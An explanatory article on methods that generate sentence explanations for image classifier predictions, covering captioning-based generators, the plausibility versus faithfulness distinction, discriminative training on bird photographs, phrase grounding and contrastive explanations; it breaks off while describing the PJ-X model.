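# Generating natural-language explanations for image classifier predictions

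## What does it mean for an image classifier to explain its label in a sentence?

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image one or more labels from a fixed list. Researchers build classifiers to name the species in a bird photograph, the disease in a chest X-ray or the activity in a video still. The classifier outputs a label and a score, without a reason. Since the mid-2010s, computer vision researchers have tried to supply the reason by generating a sentence such as "this is a western grebe because it has a red eye", usually called a natural-language or textual explanation of the prediction. But anyone with a field guide can write a good sentence about a grebe without consulting the classifier. The main question about any of these methods is therefore whether its sentences name what the classifier used or only what a person would find convincing.

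### From photograph to label

Take a photograph of a western grebe, a long-necked black and white waterbird. To a computer it is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, write what happens next as two functions. An encoder $f$, which is a neural network of many layers, compresses the image $x$ into a feature vector $z = f(x)$, a much shorter list of numbers. A classification head $g$ then turns the vector into one raw score per label, the logit, so that the logit for label $c$ is $y_c = g_c(z)$. In most classifiers the head is a single layer, and each logit is just a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$ plus a constant. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities,

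$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}},$$

and the label with the highest probability becomes the prediction.

The grebe sentence comes from *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), an early and much-copied work in the field. Its bird classifier used a feature vector of 8,192 numbers, chose among 200 North American species and was right 84% of the time. A classifier like this learns from photographs labeled with species names, but not with parts such as eyes or beaks. Training adjusts the network's weights until the correct names get high scores. None of the 8,192 numbers is therefore labeled "red eye". One of them may rise when a red eye is in view, or the redness may be spread over several hundred, mixed up with ripples on the water. The network can use any cue that separates the species in the training photographs, and water is a useful cue for a waterbird.

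### From photograph to sentence

The words have to come from somewhere else, and the first place researchers looked was image captioning. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, took an encoder that already knew how to classify, removed its head, and passed the vector to a recurrent network, which handles a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The network starts from a special start word and gives every word in its dictionary a probability of coming next. The system picks one, say "this", feeds it back in, gets a new set of probabilities, picks "bird", and goes on until it picks a special stop word. The probability of a whole sentence $S$ for an image $I$ is the product of the steps:

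$$p(S \mid I) = \prod_t p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1}).$$

One common way to pick the words is to draw each at random according to the probabilities. Another is beam search, which keeps the $k$ best unfinished sentences at every step. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20. Keeping only one lowered their results by an average of 2 points on BLEU, a score that measures how many words and phrases in a generated caption also occur in human ones.

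A captioning network's only training objective is to raise the probability of each word that a human captioner wrote for the image. The network may produce "red eye" because the feature vector encodes the eye, or because "red eye" tends to follow "long white neck" in the training captions, and the reader can't tell which.

Many later methods connect pictures to words through CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (they used 32,768), compares every image with every text, and moves the vectors of the $N$ true pairs closer together and those of the $N^2 - N$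 false pairs apart. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The trained model can classify images without further training. The user writes "A photo of a {label}" for each label on a list, and CLIP picks the label whose text is closest to the image. With this method, and by averaging over different wordings, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This matched a well-known classifier that had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million examples.

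CLIP is attractive for explanation because it scores how well any phrase fits any picture. Yamauchi and colleagues describe a photo of a brambling, a finch with an orange breast, among scattered seeds. Two earlier methods that rank phrases by CLIP similarity produced "feeding on ground" and "birdseed". Both phrases fit the scene, but both would also fit many other birds. Because CLIP similarity measures only how well a phrase fits the picture, it can't show whether the seeds affected the label.

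### Description, definition and explanation

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish between descriptions, definitions and explanations. A description is a sentence about what the image shows, written without regard to any label. For the grebe, an ordinary captioning system might mention a large bird with a white neck and a black back, in the water, which is also true of a Laysan albatross sitting on the sea. A definition depends on the label alone, so every image of a species gets the same sentence. Their definition model described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, including one photographed bird that had none. An explanation has to be true of the image and also distinguish its class from others. For the grebe, it mentions the long white neck, the pointed yellow beak and the red eye, and the red eye rules out the albatross.

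Neither of these two conditions refers to the classifier, though both are sensible and are what most people would want from a birdwatcher. Suppose two classifiers label the photograph "western grebe", one based on the eye and the other based on the water. The sentence about the red eye meets both conditions in both cases, but it is wrong about how the second classifier reached its label.

Hendricks and colleagues explicitly distinguished justification, which describes how the visual evidence fits the label, from introspection, which describes how the model arrived at it. Their example of introspection was "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", where a filter is one of the small pattern detectors inside the network. They chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who don't know computer vision. The example makes that choice look easier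 than it is, because introspection can also be written in terms those people understand. If filter 2 responds to red eyes, the explanation can include that, and some later methods try to do this.

A fair defence of justification is that people do it too. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), which describes an early system that wrote reasons and pointed at image regions, notes that human explanations need not match the person's initial reasoning, and grants that the system's own text may not reflect the model's decision process. That standard is fine for teaching someone about birds, but poor for deciding whether to rely on the classifier at a different lake.

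### Plausible and faithful

The field now mostly uses another pair of terms for this, plausibility and faithfulness, taken from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) applies the same definitions to image classifiers and classifies captioning methods as plausible but unfaithful.

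An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the classifier chose its label. In an invented example, a classifier has learned to recognise huskies from photographs in which every husky stands on snow and no other dog does. Given a new photograph of a husky on snow, it outputs "husky", and an explanation generator adds "because it has pointed ears and a thick grey coat". This is plausible, since the label is right and the dog has the pointed ears typical of huskies. But it is not faithful, because painting over the ears barely changes the score, while replacing the snow with grass changes the label to "German shepherd". The faithful explanation would be "because there is snow on the ground". Most readers would mark that down as a silly reason, although it is the only one of the two explanations that would alert them to the classifier's reliance on the background.

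Snow here is a spurious cue, a feature that appears with a label in the training data but does not define it. This case varies a real experiment from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which the snow appeared with wolves. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 hand-picked pictures, so that it output "wolf" for whatever stood on snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 12 suggested snow as a feature the model might be using. After the students saw which image regions had driven the predictions, 25 suggested snow, and the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. The experiment was small and the group unusually expert, but the students still needed to see the regions to become sure of the snow. A fluent sentence about ears would presumably have made them less likely to suspect it.

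Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a stated reason, and assumes the model used that reason. They also argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. Ratings from human readers therefore measure only plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the image or the network, as in the example of the painted-over ears.

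Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation only approximates the model's process, so it loses information, and a dozen words cannot convey 8,192 numbers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than reject it over a single counterexample. Utility is a third quality, which measures whether the explanation helps someone do what they set out to do. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats it as separate from the other two.

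### What a sentence adds to a heatmap

The main alternative to a sentence explanation is a heatmap, an overlay that colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the prediction. Researchers compute heatmaps from the classifier itself. Heatmaps are older than sentence explanations and usually take less computation.

A heatmap falls short as an explanation mostly because the region it highlights contains many things at once. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, that highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered. Worse, Achtibat and colleagues found that heatmaps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever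 the bird. Viewers have to guess which feature mattered, and may guess wrong. Yamauchi and colleagues make the same point with a snake, where "snake body" and "scaly texture" are different reasons for the label but occupy nearly the same pixels.

A sentence can also use a word like "no" to say that a feature is missing. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, give the example of a green metallic sweat bee, which an expert recognises by its green head and thorax, the pollen on its hind legs, and the absence of a fuzzy body and of dense hair on the hind legs. A highlight cannot mark the absent fuzz in the photograph, so their system has to retrieve pictures of fuzzy bees to show what is missing. Sentences can also join features with "and" or "or" to say that two count only in combination or that either is enough, which a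 highlight cannot express.

Highlighting part of an image sometimes explains an answer better than a sentence does. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built a system that answers questions about images and gives both a sentence and a highlighted region as its explanation. When asked whether a man was leaning forward, it produced a correct but useless sentence about him riding a wave, while the highlight on his body made the answer clear. Posture and exact position are hard to put into words, so sentences about them often describe the general scene instead. For the question "Is it cloudy?", the sentence was more useful because it mentioned a clear blue sky, which a few highlighted patches of sky couldn't convey.

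Heatmaps, like sentences, can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Mirhaji and colleagues cite checks in which some heatmap methods were insensitive to the model's own parameters, which is strong evidence against those methods. But a sentence can be wrong in more ways, because "red eye" is a more specific claim than a highlighted area around the head.

### How the methods differ

Methods for generating these sentences differ in when they add the explanation component, whether they produce the label or the reason first, and whether they require example explanations written by people.

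A post hoc method explains a classifier that is already trained and leaves it unchanged, which is practical for anyone who already has a classifier in service. The alternative is to train the classifier and the explanation generator together. Wojciechowski and colleagues object that this often reduces accuracy, and that several such systems don't use the predicted rationales to choose the class. But joint training can in principle change the classifier so that its reasons become easier to express. In one variant of *WeNLEX* (2026), a system for chest X-rays, the training signal from the explanations also changes the classifier. A method can be post hoc without its explanations being faithful to the classifier. Wojciechowski and colleagues' post hoc method starts from the neurons that contributed most to the prediction. Mirhaji and colleagues' method, also post hoc, picks the expert-written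 rule that best fits the predicted label and the output of separately trained concept detectors, and they state that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal process.

The order of label and reason matters because a reason generated after the label cannot have influenced it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that nothing in this structure guarantees that the two agree, though the reason can still accurately describe the decision after the fact. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defines explanatory faithfulness as requiring that the explanation reflect the decision process. Causal faithfulness also requires that the prediction depend on the explanation, which is possible only when the reason is generated first.

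Reason-first designs can be strict or loose. In the strict form, the label depends only on the words. *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022) comes close to this. A language model lists visual features for each category, and the classifier picks the category whose features best match the image. In the loose form, one model writes a reason and then a label, with access to the original input throughout. Vision-language models, which are large models that take images and text as input and write text, work this way. Such a model can write a good reason and then choose the label without using it. For text-only language models, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found no gain in measured faithfulness from explaining first, perhaps because the models did not need the reasoning to get the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to test any claim that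 a design is interpretable by construction applies to the strict form as well.

The last difference is in the data. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) distinguishes zero-shot methods, which use no example explanations, from generators trained on such examples and from concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then compute the label from those. Example explanations help a generator write fluent, sensible sentences. But the annotators who write the examples are explaining why a person would call the bird a grebe, and have usually never seen the classifier at work, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg hold that a generator trained on such text has no guarantee of faithfulness. Zero-shot methods look for the reason in the classifier's own features instead of copying annotators, but they still need a source of words.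 Yamauchi and colleagues choose from a concept bank, a list of candidate phrases that a language model and a vision-language model write after being given the label. For the husky, "snow on the ground" can be the explanation only if one of those two models proposed it.

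## How is an image-captioning model turned into an explanation generator?

An ordinary captioning network has no connection to the classifier's label. In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues added one to an existing captioning model by giving it the predicted species as an extra input and rewarding it during training for sentences from which a reader could guess the species. Several later systems kept the label input, including Park and colleagues' system, which adds a mask that marks the evidence.

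### The label as an input

The explanation generator starts from a captioning model with two LSTMs, one stacked on the other. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that control what stays in its memory. At each step, the lower LSTM takes the previous word and outputs a vector that summarises the sentence so far. The upper LSTM combines this vector with the photograph's feature vector, which comes from the bird classifier, and outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The system then draws the next word at random according to those probabilities.

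Hendricks and colleagues also fed the species label into the upper LSTM, using the true species in training and the classifier's prediction in use. They reasoned that a network working from the image alone might mistake a red eye for a red eyebrow, and that the species would show which is more likely. The numerical form of the label that worked best came from another LSTM, which they trained to write sentences about the photographs. They averaged the contents of its memory over the sentences for each species, so the input for "downy woodpecker" is a summary of typical sentences about downy woodpeckers.

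Each training example consists of a photograph, its species and a sentence that a person wrote about the photograph. At every position the network receives the human words so far and has to predict the next one. The relevance loss measures how badly it does:

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(I,\,C,\,w)}\;\sum_{t}\,\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\, I,\, C).$$

The outer sum runs over the $N$ examples in a batch, each with an image $I$, a species $C$ and a human sentence $w$, and the inner sum runs over the words $w_t$ of that sentence. A human word adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it probability 0.5, and 3.0 if the network gave it probability 0.05. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would train the network to avoid what people wrote, but it is clear from the surrounding text that the standard loss was meant.

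### A reward for identifying the species

The relevance loss rewards the model equally for "grey wings" and "red eye" if people wrote both phrases. These writers were describing photographs, not telling species apart, and some of them left out the bronzed cowbird's striking red eyes. The loss also scores one word at a time, so it can't measure whether the sentence as a whole is distinctive. Many birds are black and many have red eyes, but "an all black bird with a bright red eye" points to the bronzed cowbird.

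Hendricks and colleagues therefore trained a separate sentence classifier, another LSTM, which reads a sentence without the photograph and outputs a probability for each of the 200 species. On human sentences that it had not trained on, it picked the right species 22% of the time, where guessing would give 0.5%. They think the figure is low partly because many of the sentences, such as one about a white bird with grey wings, fit several species. They then froze this classifier and used it to score the generator's output. For each training photograph the generator draws a complete sentence $\tilde{w}$, and the reward is the probability that the sentence classifier assigns to the true species:

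$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C\mid\tilde{w}).$$

The sentence classifier gave one human-written sentence, about a mostly black bird with some red and yellow in its wing, a score of 0.99 for the red-winged blackbird. Freezing this classifier is a sensible precaution, because if it kept training alongside the explanation generator, both networks could presumably come to associate some odd phrase with "cardinal".

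The full objective, which training minimises, combines the relevance loss with the average reward over the sentences the generator might draw:

$$L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. The second term, the discriminative loss, does not involve the image classifier. The phrase "red eye" gets the same reward whether or not the eye is visible in the photograph and whether or not the image classifier relied on it.

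### Getting a gradient past the sampled words

Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how a tiny change to each weight would alter the objective, then adjusting the weight accordingly. This requires every step between the weight and the objective to be smooth, and drawing a word isn't. Suppose "short" has probability 0.70, "red" has 0.30, and the system draws "short". If a tiny change to a weight raises 0.70 to 0.7001, the draw is still "short" and the reward stays the same. A slightly larger change might change the draw to "red", and the reward would change abruptly. The slope of the reward for a drawn sentence is therefore zero or undefined, so it can't be used to decide which way to move the weights.

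The average reward over all possible sentences does change smoothly, because the probabilities do. REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning, uses this fact:

$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}[R_D] = \sum_{\tilde{w}} R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W\, p(\tilde{w}) = \sum_{\tilde{w}} p(\tilde{w})\,R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W\log p(\tilde{w})\right].$$

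The middle step holds because the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. The system doesn't need to differentiate the reward, which is a constant for a given sentence. The last expression is an average over too many possible sentences to compute directly, so the system estimates it by sampling. It draws a sentence, looks up its reward, and raises the sentence's log-probability in proportion to that reward.

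An invented example with only two possible sentences illustrates one update. For a photograph of a bronzed cowbird, the generator writes "this is a black bird with a red eye" with probability 0.2 and "this is a black bird with a short beak" with probability 0.8. The sentence classifier gives them rewards of 0.6 and 0.1. A single weight $\theta$, which starts at $-1.39$, controls the choice, and the red-eye sentence has probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At this starting value, raising $\theta$ increases the log-probability of the red-eye sentence at a rate of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and decreases that of the short-beak sentence at a rate of $0.2$.

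If the system draws the red-eye sentence, the update is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ rises to $-0.91$ and the probability of the red-eye sentence rises from 0.20 to 0.29. If the system draws the short-beak sentence, the update is $0.1 \times (-0.2) = -0.02$, and the probability of the red-eye sentence falls to 0.197. The short-beak sentence becomes slightly more likely in this case because its reward is above zero. But the average update is $0.2 \times 0.48 + 0.8 \times (-0.02) = 0.08$, which equals the slope of the average reward, and over many draws the red-eye sentence becomes the more likely one. In the real system, the relevance loss updates the same weights at the same time, making the sentences people wrote about that photograph more likely.

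### Results on the bird photographs

The experiments used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and five descriptions of each photograph, gathered by another team. Hendricks and colleagues compared their full model with the description and definition models from the previous section, and with versions that had only one of the two changes. They also added the discriminative loss to the definition model, which works from the label alone.

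| Model | Image input | Label input | Discriminative loss | CIDEr (higher is better) | Class rank (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | yes | no | no | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | no | yes | no | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Label only added | yes | yes | no | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Loss only added | yes | no | yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
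| Definition with loss | no | yes | yes | 51.7 | 15.5 | not ranked |
| Full model | yes | yes | yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

CIDEr counts the phrases that a generated sentence shares with the human sentences for the same photograph, giving more weight to rare phrases, so it measures resemblance to human descriptions, not agreement with the classifier. Class rank is the average position of the right species when all 200 species are ranked by how similar their human sentences are to each generated sentence.

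The full model scores highest on every measure. Most of its gain in CIDEr comes from the discriminative loss. Adding only the label to the description model raises the score by 2.7 points, while adding only the loss raises it by 9.9. The loss also made the sentences much easier to classify. The sentence classifier identified the species from 59% of the full model's sentences but only 22% of the description model's. Hendricks and colleagues rightly treat that comparison as unfair, since the full model was trained to raise this number.

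The definition model with the loss, which is given no image, scores 51.7, almost the same as the image-based model with the loss but no label. Adding the photograph raises the score by 5 points and moves the right species up by a little over two places. The image clearly helps, but a model can achieve much of the improvement over plain description without the image.

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five original models' sentences for 91 photographs by how well they explained the species. Random ordering would give every model an average rank of 3, and the actual averages ranged only from 2.78 to 3.22. With two raters, some of these differences may be noise. Still, the definition model, which had no access to the photograph, came second, ahead of both image-based models that lacked one of the changes. The bird watchers evidently accepted sentences that would suit the species in a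 field guide. Their approval therefore doesn't show that a sentence depends on the image, let alone that it reports what the classifier used. The model with the loss but no label ranked last despite its high CIDEr score, so the automatic score didn't match their judgment.

Hendricks and colleagues also showed crowd workers a sentence and two photographs and asked which photograph the sentence matched. At least four of five workers chose correctly for 112 of 200 images (56%) when the sentence was an explanation and for 104 (52%) when it was a description.

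### Attributes that are not in the picture

The label input helps the generator choose between a red eye and a red eyebrow, but it also lets the generator predict words without using the photograph. The label vector is itself derived from sentences about the species. If most of those sentences mention a red spot, "red spot" is a good guess whenever that label appears. The relevance loss rewards this guess on most training photographs of that species, and the discriminative loss rewards it on all of them if the spot is distinctive.

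Hendricks and colleagues tested how strongly the label influences the explanation by giving the generator wrong labels. They took photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and generated a sentence for each under all three names. When labelled as a painted bunting, the cliff swallow was described as having "a red belly and a blue head". The oriole, under the same label, became "a colorful bird with a red belly green head and a yellow throat", exactly the sentence generated for the real painted bunting. They point out that an oriole is yellow-orange, so red and yellow are at least close, and that the swallow's description did not include a green head. The image may therefore have had some influence, but an identical sentence for two different species suggests that the label had more.

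The generator responds similarly to a classifier's real mistakes. When the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, the generator described a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak. Hendricks and colleagues observe that such explanations often name features that the photograph shares with the wrong species. Those features may have caused the mistake, in which case the explanation would help anyone debugging the classifier. But the generator would favor features that fit both the photograph and the label whatever had caused the error. The explanation sounds reasonable to a person who doesn't know albatrosses, even though it supports the wrong species.

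Even with the right label, the model can still describe features that aren't visible in the image. In *FLEX*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019) ran the 2016 model on two photographs of Le Conte's sparrows in different poses. It produced the same sentence about black streaks on the crown for both, although the streaks are out of sight in one of them.

### Checking each phrase against the image

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to remove such errors without retraining the original generator. They had it generate 100 candidate sentences for each photograph and built a second system, the phrase critic, to pick the one that best fits the image.

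A set of grammar rules first cuts each sentence into attribute phrases, either adjectives with a noun ("red and orange head") or a noun with a verb and an adjective ("feathers are speckled"). For each phrase, a grounding model then proposes a set of boxes in the photograph, compares the phrase with the contents of each, and returns the best box and a score. The model was trained on Visual Genome, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled regions, without any part labels for the bird photographs.

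The raw scores are hard to compare. A correct "yellow belly" may score well below a correct "yellow eye" simply because a belly has vaguer edges. So the critic takes the whole list of phrases, regions and scores, runs it through an LSTM and a small two-layer network, and outputs a single relevance score $S_r$ for the sentence. It learns from pairs of sentences about the same photograph, a true one with score $S_r^p$ and a false one with score $S_r^n$, using the loss

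$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; S_r^n - S_r^p + 1).$$

The loss is zero once the true sentence scores at least 1 higher than the false one. If the true sentence scores 0.4 and the false one 0.1, the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

This works because of how the false sentences are chosen. Hendricks and colleagues made ten for each image by changing details in the true sentence, so that "red head" became "black head" or "yellow belly" became "yellow beak". The critic then has to check the colour of the head, because the rest of the sentence may be correct. A human sentence about another photograph is often too obviously wrong to be useful for training the critic, or happens to be true of this bird too.

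The system discards candidate explanations to which the generator gave a log-probability below $-5$, then chooses the one with the highest relevance score. Without this fluency filter, a sentence that mentioned a long neck twice could be chosen, since both mentions would match the picture. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) lists scored candidates for a Brewer's blackbird. The highest-scoring candidate, at 1.46, described a black bird with a white eye and a long pointy black beak, and the lowest, at $-2.88$, described a shiny all-blue bird with a yellow eye.

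For the main evaluation, crowd workers checked phrases for 2,000 test photographs. A phrase counted as correct if at least two of three workers found it in the image. Every phrase was correct in 52.10% of sentences when the system chose candidates by fluency alone, and in 61.97% when it used the critic. These figures come from the paper's table, but its running text gives 51.49% and 59.67%, so the gain is between eight and ten points. Choosing by the grounding model's average raw score did slightly worse than fluency alone, at 49.85%, which supports training a critic on top of that model.

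The share of correct phrases rises much less, from 76.64% to 77.96%. The larger gain in fully correct sentences means that either the remaining errors are concentrated in fewer sentences or the chosen sentences make fewer claims. Nearly four in ten explanations still contain something false. In one case, the chosen sentence gave a bird a red beak, when the beak was black and the bird was holding a red fruit.

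The critic can catch a mention of streaks that aren't visible on the sparrow, but it has no information about how the classifier reached its label. The critic and the grounding model are separate networks that check whether a phrase fits the photograph. A sentence about a husky's pointed ears would pass even if the classifier had used only the snow.

### Why this species and not that one

The critic can also help explain why a bird is not some other species. To explain why a photograph of a crested auklet does not show a red-faced cormorant, for example, the system finds the most similar cormorant photograph, generates an explanation for it, and picks the phrase that fits the auklet worst. It then negates that phrase to explain that the bird is not a red-faced cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill.

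Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, had already taken the opposite approach to the same question, looking for features that the bird has and a named rival species lacks. The discriminative loss of 2016 favours features that separate a species from the other 199 on average. A long beak helps identify a bird as a hummingbird, but it doesn't help distinguish a rufous hummingbird from a ruby-throated one. Collecting human explanations for every such pair would be very expensive, so they changed how the sentence is chosen without changing the training.

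Their method needs only a captioning model that takes an image and a label. It runs the model twice on the same photograph, once with the target species $c_t$ and once with the rival, or distractor, $c_d$. It then looks for the sentence $s$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\tau}\Big[\log p(s_\tau\mid s_{1:\tau-1}, c_t, I) - (1-\lambda)\log p(s_\tau\mid s_{1:\tau-1}, c_d, I)\Big].$$

The first term, the emitter, favours words that suit the target, and the second, the suppressor, penalises words that would suit the rival just as well. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the discriminative loss. At $\lambda = 1$ the rival has no effect and the model writes an ordinary caption. Because the rule is a sum over words, beam search can apply it during generation, without having to rank whole sentences afterwards.

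Their example contrasts a black-throated blue warbler with a black-and-white warbler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next word is "white" with probability 0.4 under the target label and 0.5 under the rival label, and "blue" with probabilities 0.2 and 0.02. An ordinary captioner would choose "white". With $\lambda = 0.5$, "white" scores $\log 0.4 - 0.5\log 0.5 = -0.57$ and "blue" scores $\log 0.2 - 0.5\log 0.02 = 0.35$, so the explanation generator chooses "blue".

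The explanation can change with the rival class even when the photograph and the label stay the same. Vedantam and colleagues' system explained a Tennessee warbler by its white eyebrow when the rival was a mourning warbler, which is also greenish, and by its green colour when the rival was a black-and-white warbler. People often adapt their reasons to the alternative in this way, which a fixed explanation can't do. But if $\lambda$ is too low, the model repeats itself ("green green green") because it has never trained on contrastive sentences. The method also fails when people describe two species in the same words, because the two runs of the model then match and there is nothing to contrast.

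To test the method, Vedantam and colleagues asked people to describe birds so that a reader could tell them from a given rival species, then compared the generated sentences with these descriptions using a variant of CIDEr. The best version of their method scored 18.5, and the same captioner without a rival scored 12.3. A version given only the two species names scored 16.1, which was higher than the captioner that had the photograph but no rival. As with the definition model, knowing the species was enough to do fairly well without the image. They also applied the rule to the 2016 explanation model, which had a stronger image encoder and the discriminative loss. Its score rose from 20.36 to 21.52, a smaller gain, presumably because training with that loss had already taught it much of what makes a species distinctive.

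Vedantam and colleagues say they want to teach people the difference between similar species, not to rationalise a classifier's decisions, and their method is well suited to that. A contrastive explanation of the classifier would have to identify what made the logit for one species higher than the logit for the other. The suppressor instead compares how likely a word is in descriptions of the two species, which is information about language and birds rather than about the classifier.

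### What the generator never receives

In the notation of the previous section, the classifier computes a feature vector $z = f(x)$, and its head $g$ turns $z$ into logits. The generator receives $z$ and the winning label but not $g$, whose weights determine which of the 8,192 numbers in $z$ raised the logit for "western grebe" and which were irrelevant to it.

The two classifiers in the earlier example output "western grebe" for the same photograph, one because of the red eye and the other because of the water. If they share an encoder and differ only in the weights of their heads, the generator receives the same inputs for both, so it produces the same sentences with the same probabilities. Training a separate generator for each classifier wouldn't help, because training uses the features, the true species and the human sentences, none of which depends on the head.

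The encoder learned its features to tell birds apart, so they probably keep more about beaks and plumage than a general-purpose encoder's would, and a sentence based on them is more likely to mention something that matters to the classification. But a feature vector can also encode much that plays no part in a particular prediction. Wojciechowski and colleagues argue that this limits the faithfulness of all methods that condition the text on the label and image features, because the generator has no information about the decision process. Hendricks and colleagues suggested that methods for finding a classifier's discriminative features could supply extra inputs to a model like theirs.

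Wickramanayake and colleagues give an example in which the classifier's reason differs from the human one. They used the same type of bird classifier on a photograph of a cardinal, a species that people distinguish by its black cheek patch. Covering the cheek patch lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.96 to 0.77, while covering the crown instead lowered it to 0.67, so the crown mattered more. This is only one photograph, but training a generator on human descriptions would not teach it to favor the crown in a case like this.

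They also measured how often explanations name the body part nearest the peak of a heatmap for the prediction. On the bird photographs, a plain description model scored 13.67 out of 100, the 2016 model 15.67, and their own method, which weights the features by their influence on the prediction, 17.85. This order is what we would expect from the argument about the missing head, but the differences are small, and the measure is reliable only if the heatmap is accurate.

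## Where do the training sentences come from, and what do they teach?

A generator that receives an image's features and a label learns everything else, including what counts as a reason, from its training sentences. Its explanations depend on who wrote those sentences and what instructions the writers had. Researchers have obtained these sentences by reusing descriptions, asking people to justify a correct label, converting text from other datasets and hospital reports, and having language models write them.

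### Bird descriptions reused as explanations

Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, collected the bird sentences that the 2016 generator learned from. They collected the sentences for a different task, recognising species from written descriptions without any training photographs of those species. They gathered ten sentences for each photograph in CUB (Hendricks and colleagues report five) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Workers had to describe the bird's appearance in at least ten words, using three sample sentences and a diagram that named parts such as the tarsus as guides. Nobody told them the species, and they were not allowed to name it even if they knew it. One worker described a bird with "distinctive-looking brown and white stripes all over its body" and a tail that sticks up.

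The instructions also ruled out describing the background or anything the bird was doing, which makes sense if the goal is to recognise species by their looks. But workers who followed the instructions never wrote about water, so a generator that imitates their sentences will hardly ever mention the lake when explaining a "western grebe" prediction, however much the classifier relies on it. Hendricks and colleagues stress that the sentences weren't collected as explanations and don't state why an image belongs to its class.

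### Reasons for a label the writer already knows

Park and colleagues collected two datasets in which people gave reasons. For one of them, ACT-X, they took 18,030 images from YouTube videos, covering 397 activities such as mowing a lawn or road biking. Annotators saw the image and the correct activity, and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because...". They had to use at least ten words and avoid naming the activity. The dataset has three explanations per image, 54,090 in total.

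VQA-X does the same for questions about images, with 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs. According to *Attentive Explanations*, annotators saw the image, the question and the answer, and wrote whatever should follow "because". For the question "Can these people arrest someone?" and the answer "yes", the explanation was "Because they are Vancouver police", which a banner on their motorcycles showed.

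Park and colleagues tried to leave out questions with nothing to explain, such as what colour a banana is, by favouring questions that earlier annotators had thought a child under nine couldn't answer. Many of the explanations are still easy to guess. *e-ViL* (2021), which introduced a benchmark for comparing these systems, gives an example in which a woman's activity is "surfing" because "she is riding a wave on a surfboard". A generator can learn to write that explanation from the answer alone, as the bird definition model did from the species.

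### How PJ-X points and explains

Park and colleagues used both datasets to train their Pointing and Justification model, PJ-X, which predicts a label and then explains it. For activities, an image network divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid and produces a feature vector $v_i$ for each cell $i$. The answering part gives every cell a weight, adds up the weighted vectors and chooses one of the 397 activities from the sum. This weighting is called attention, and the weights form a map of the image.

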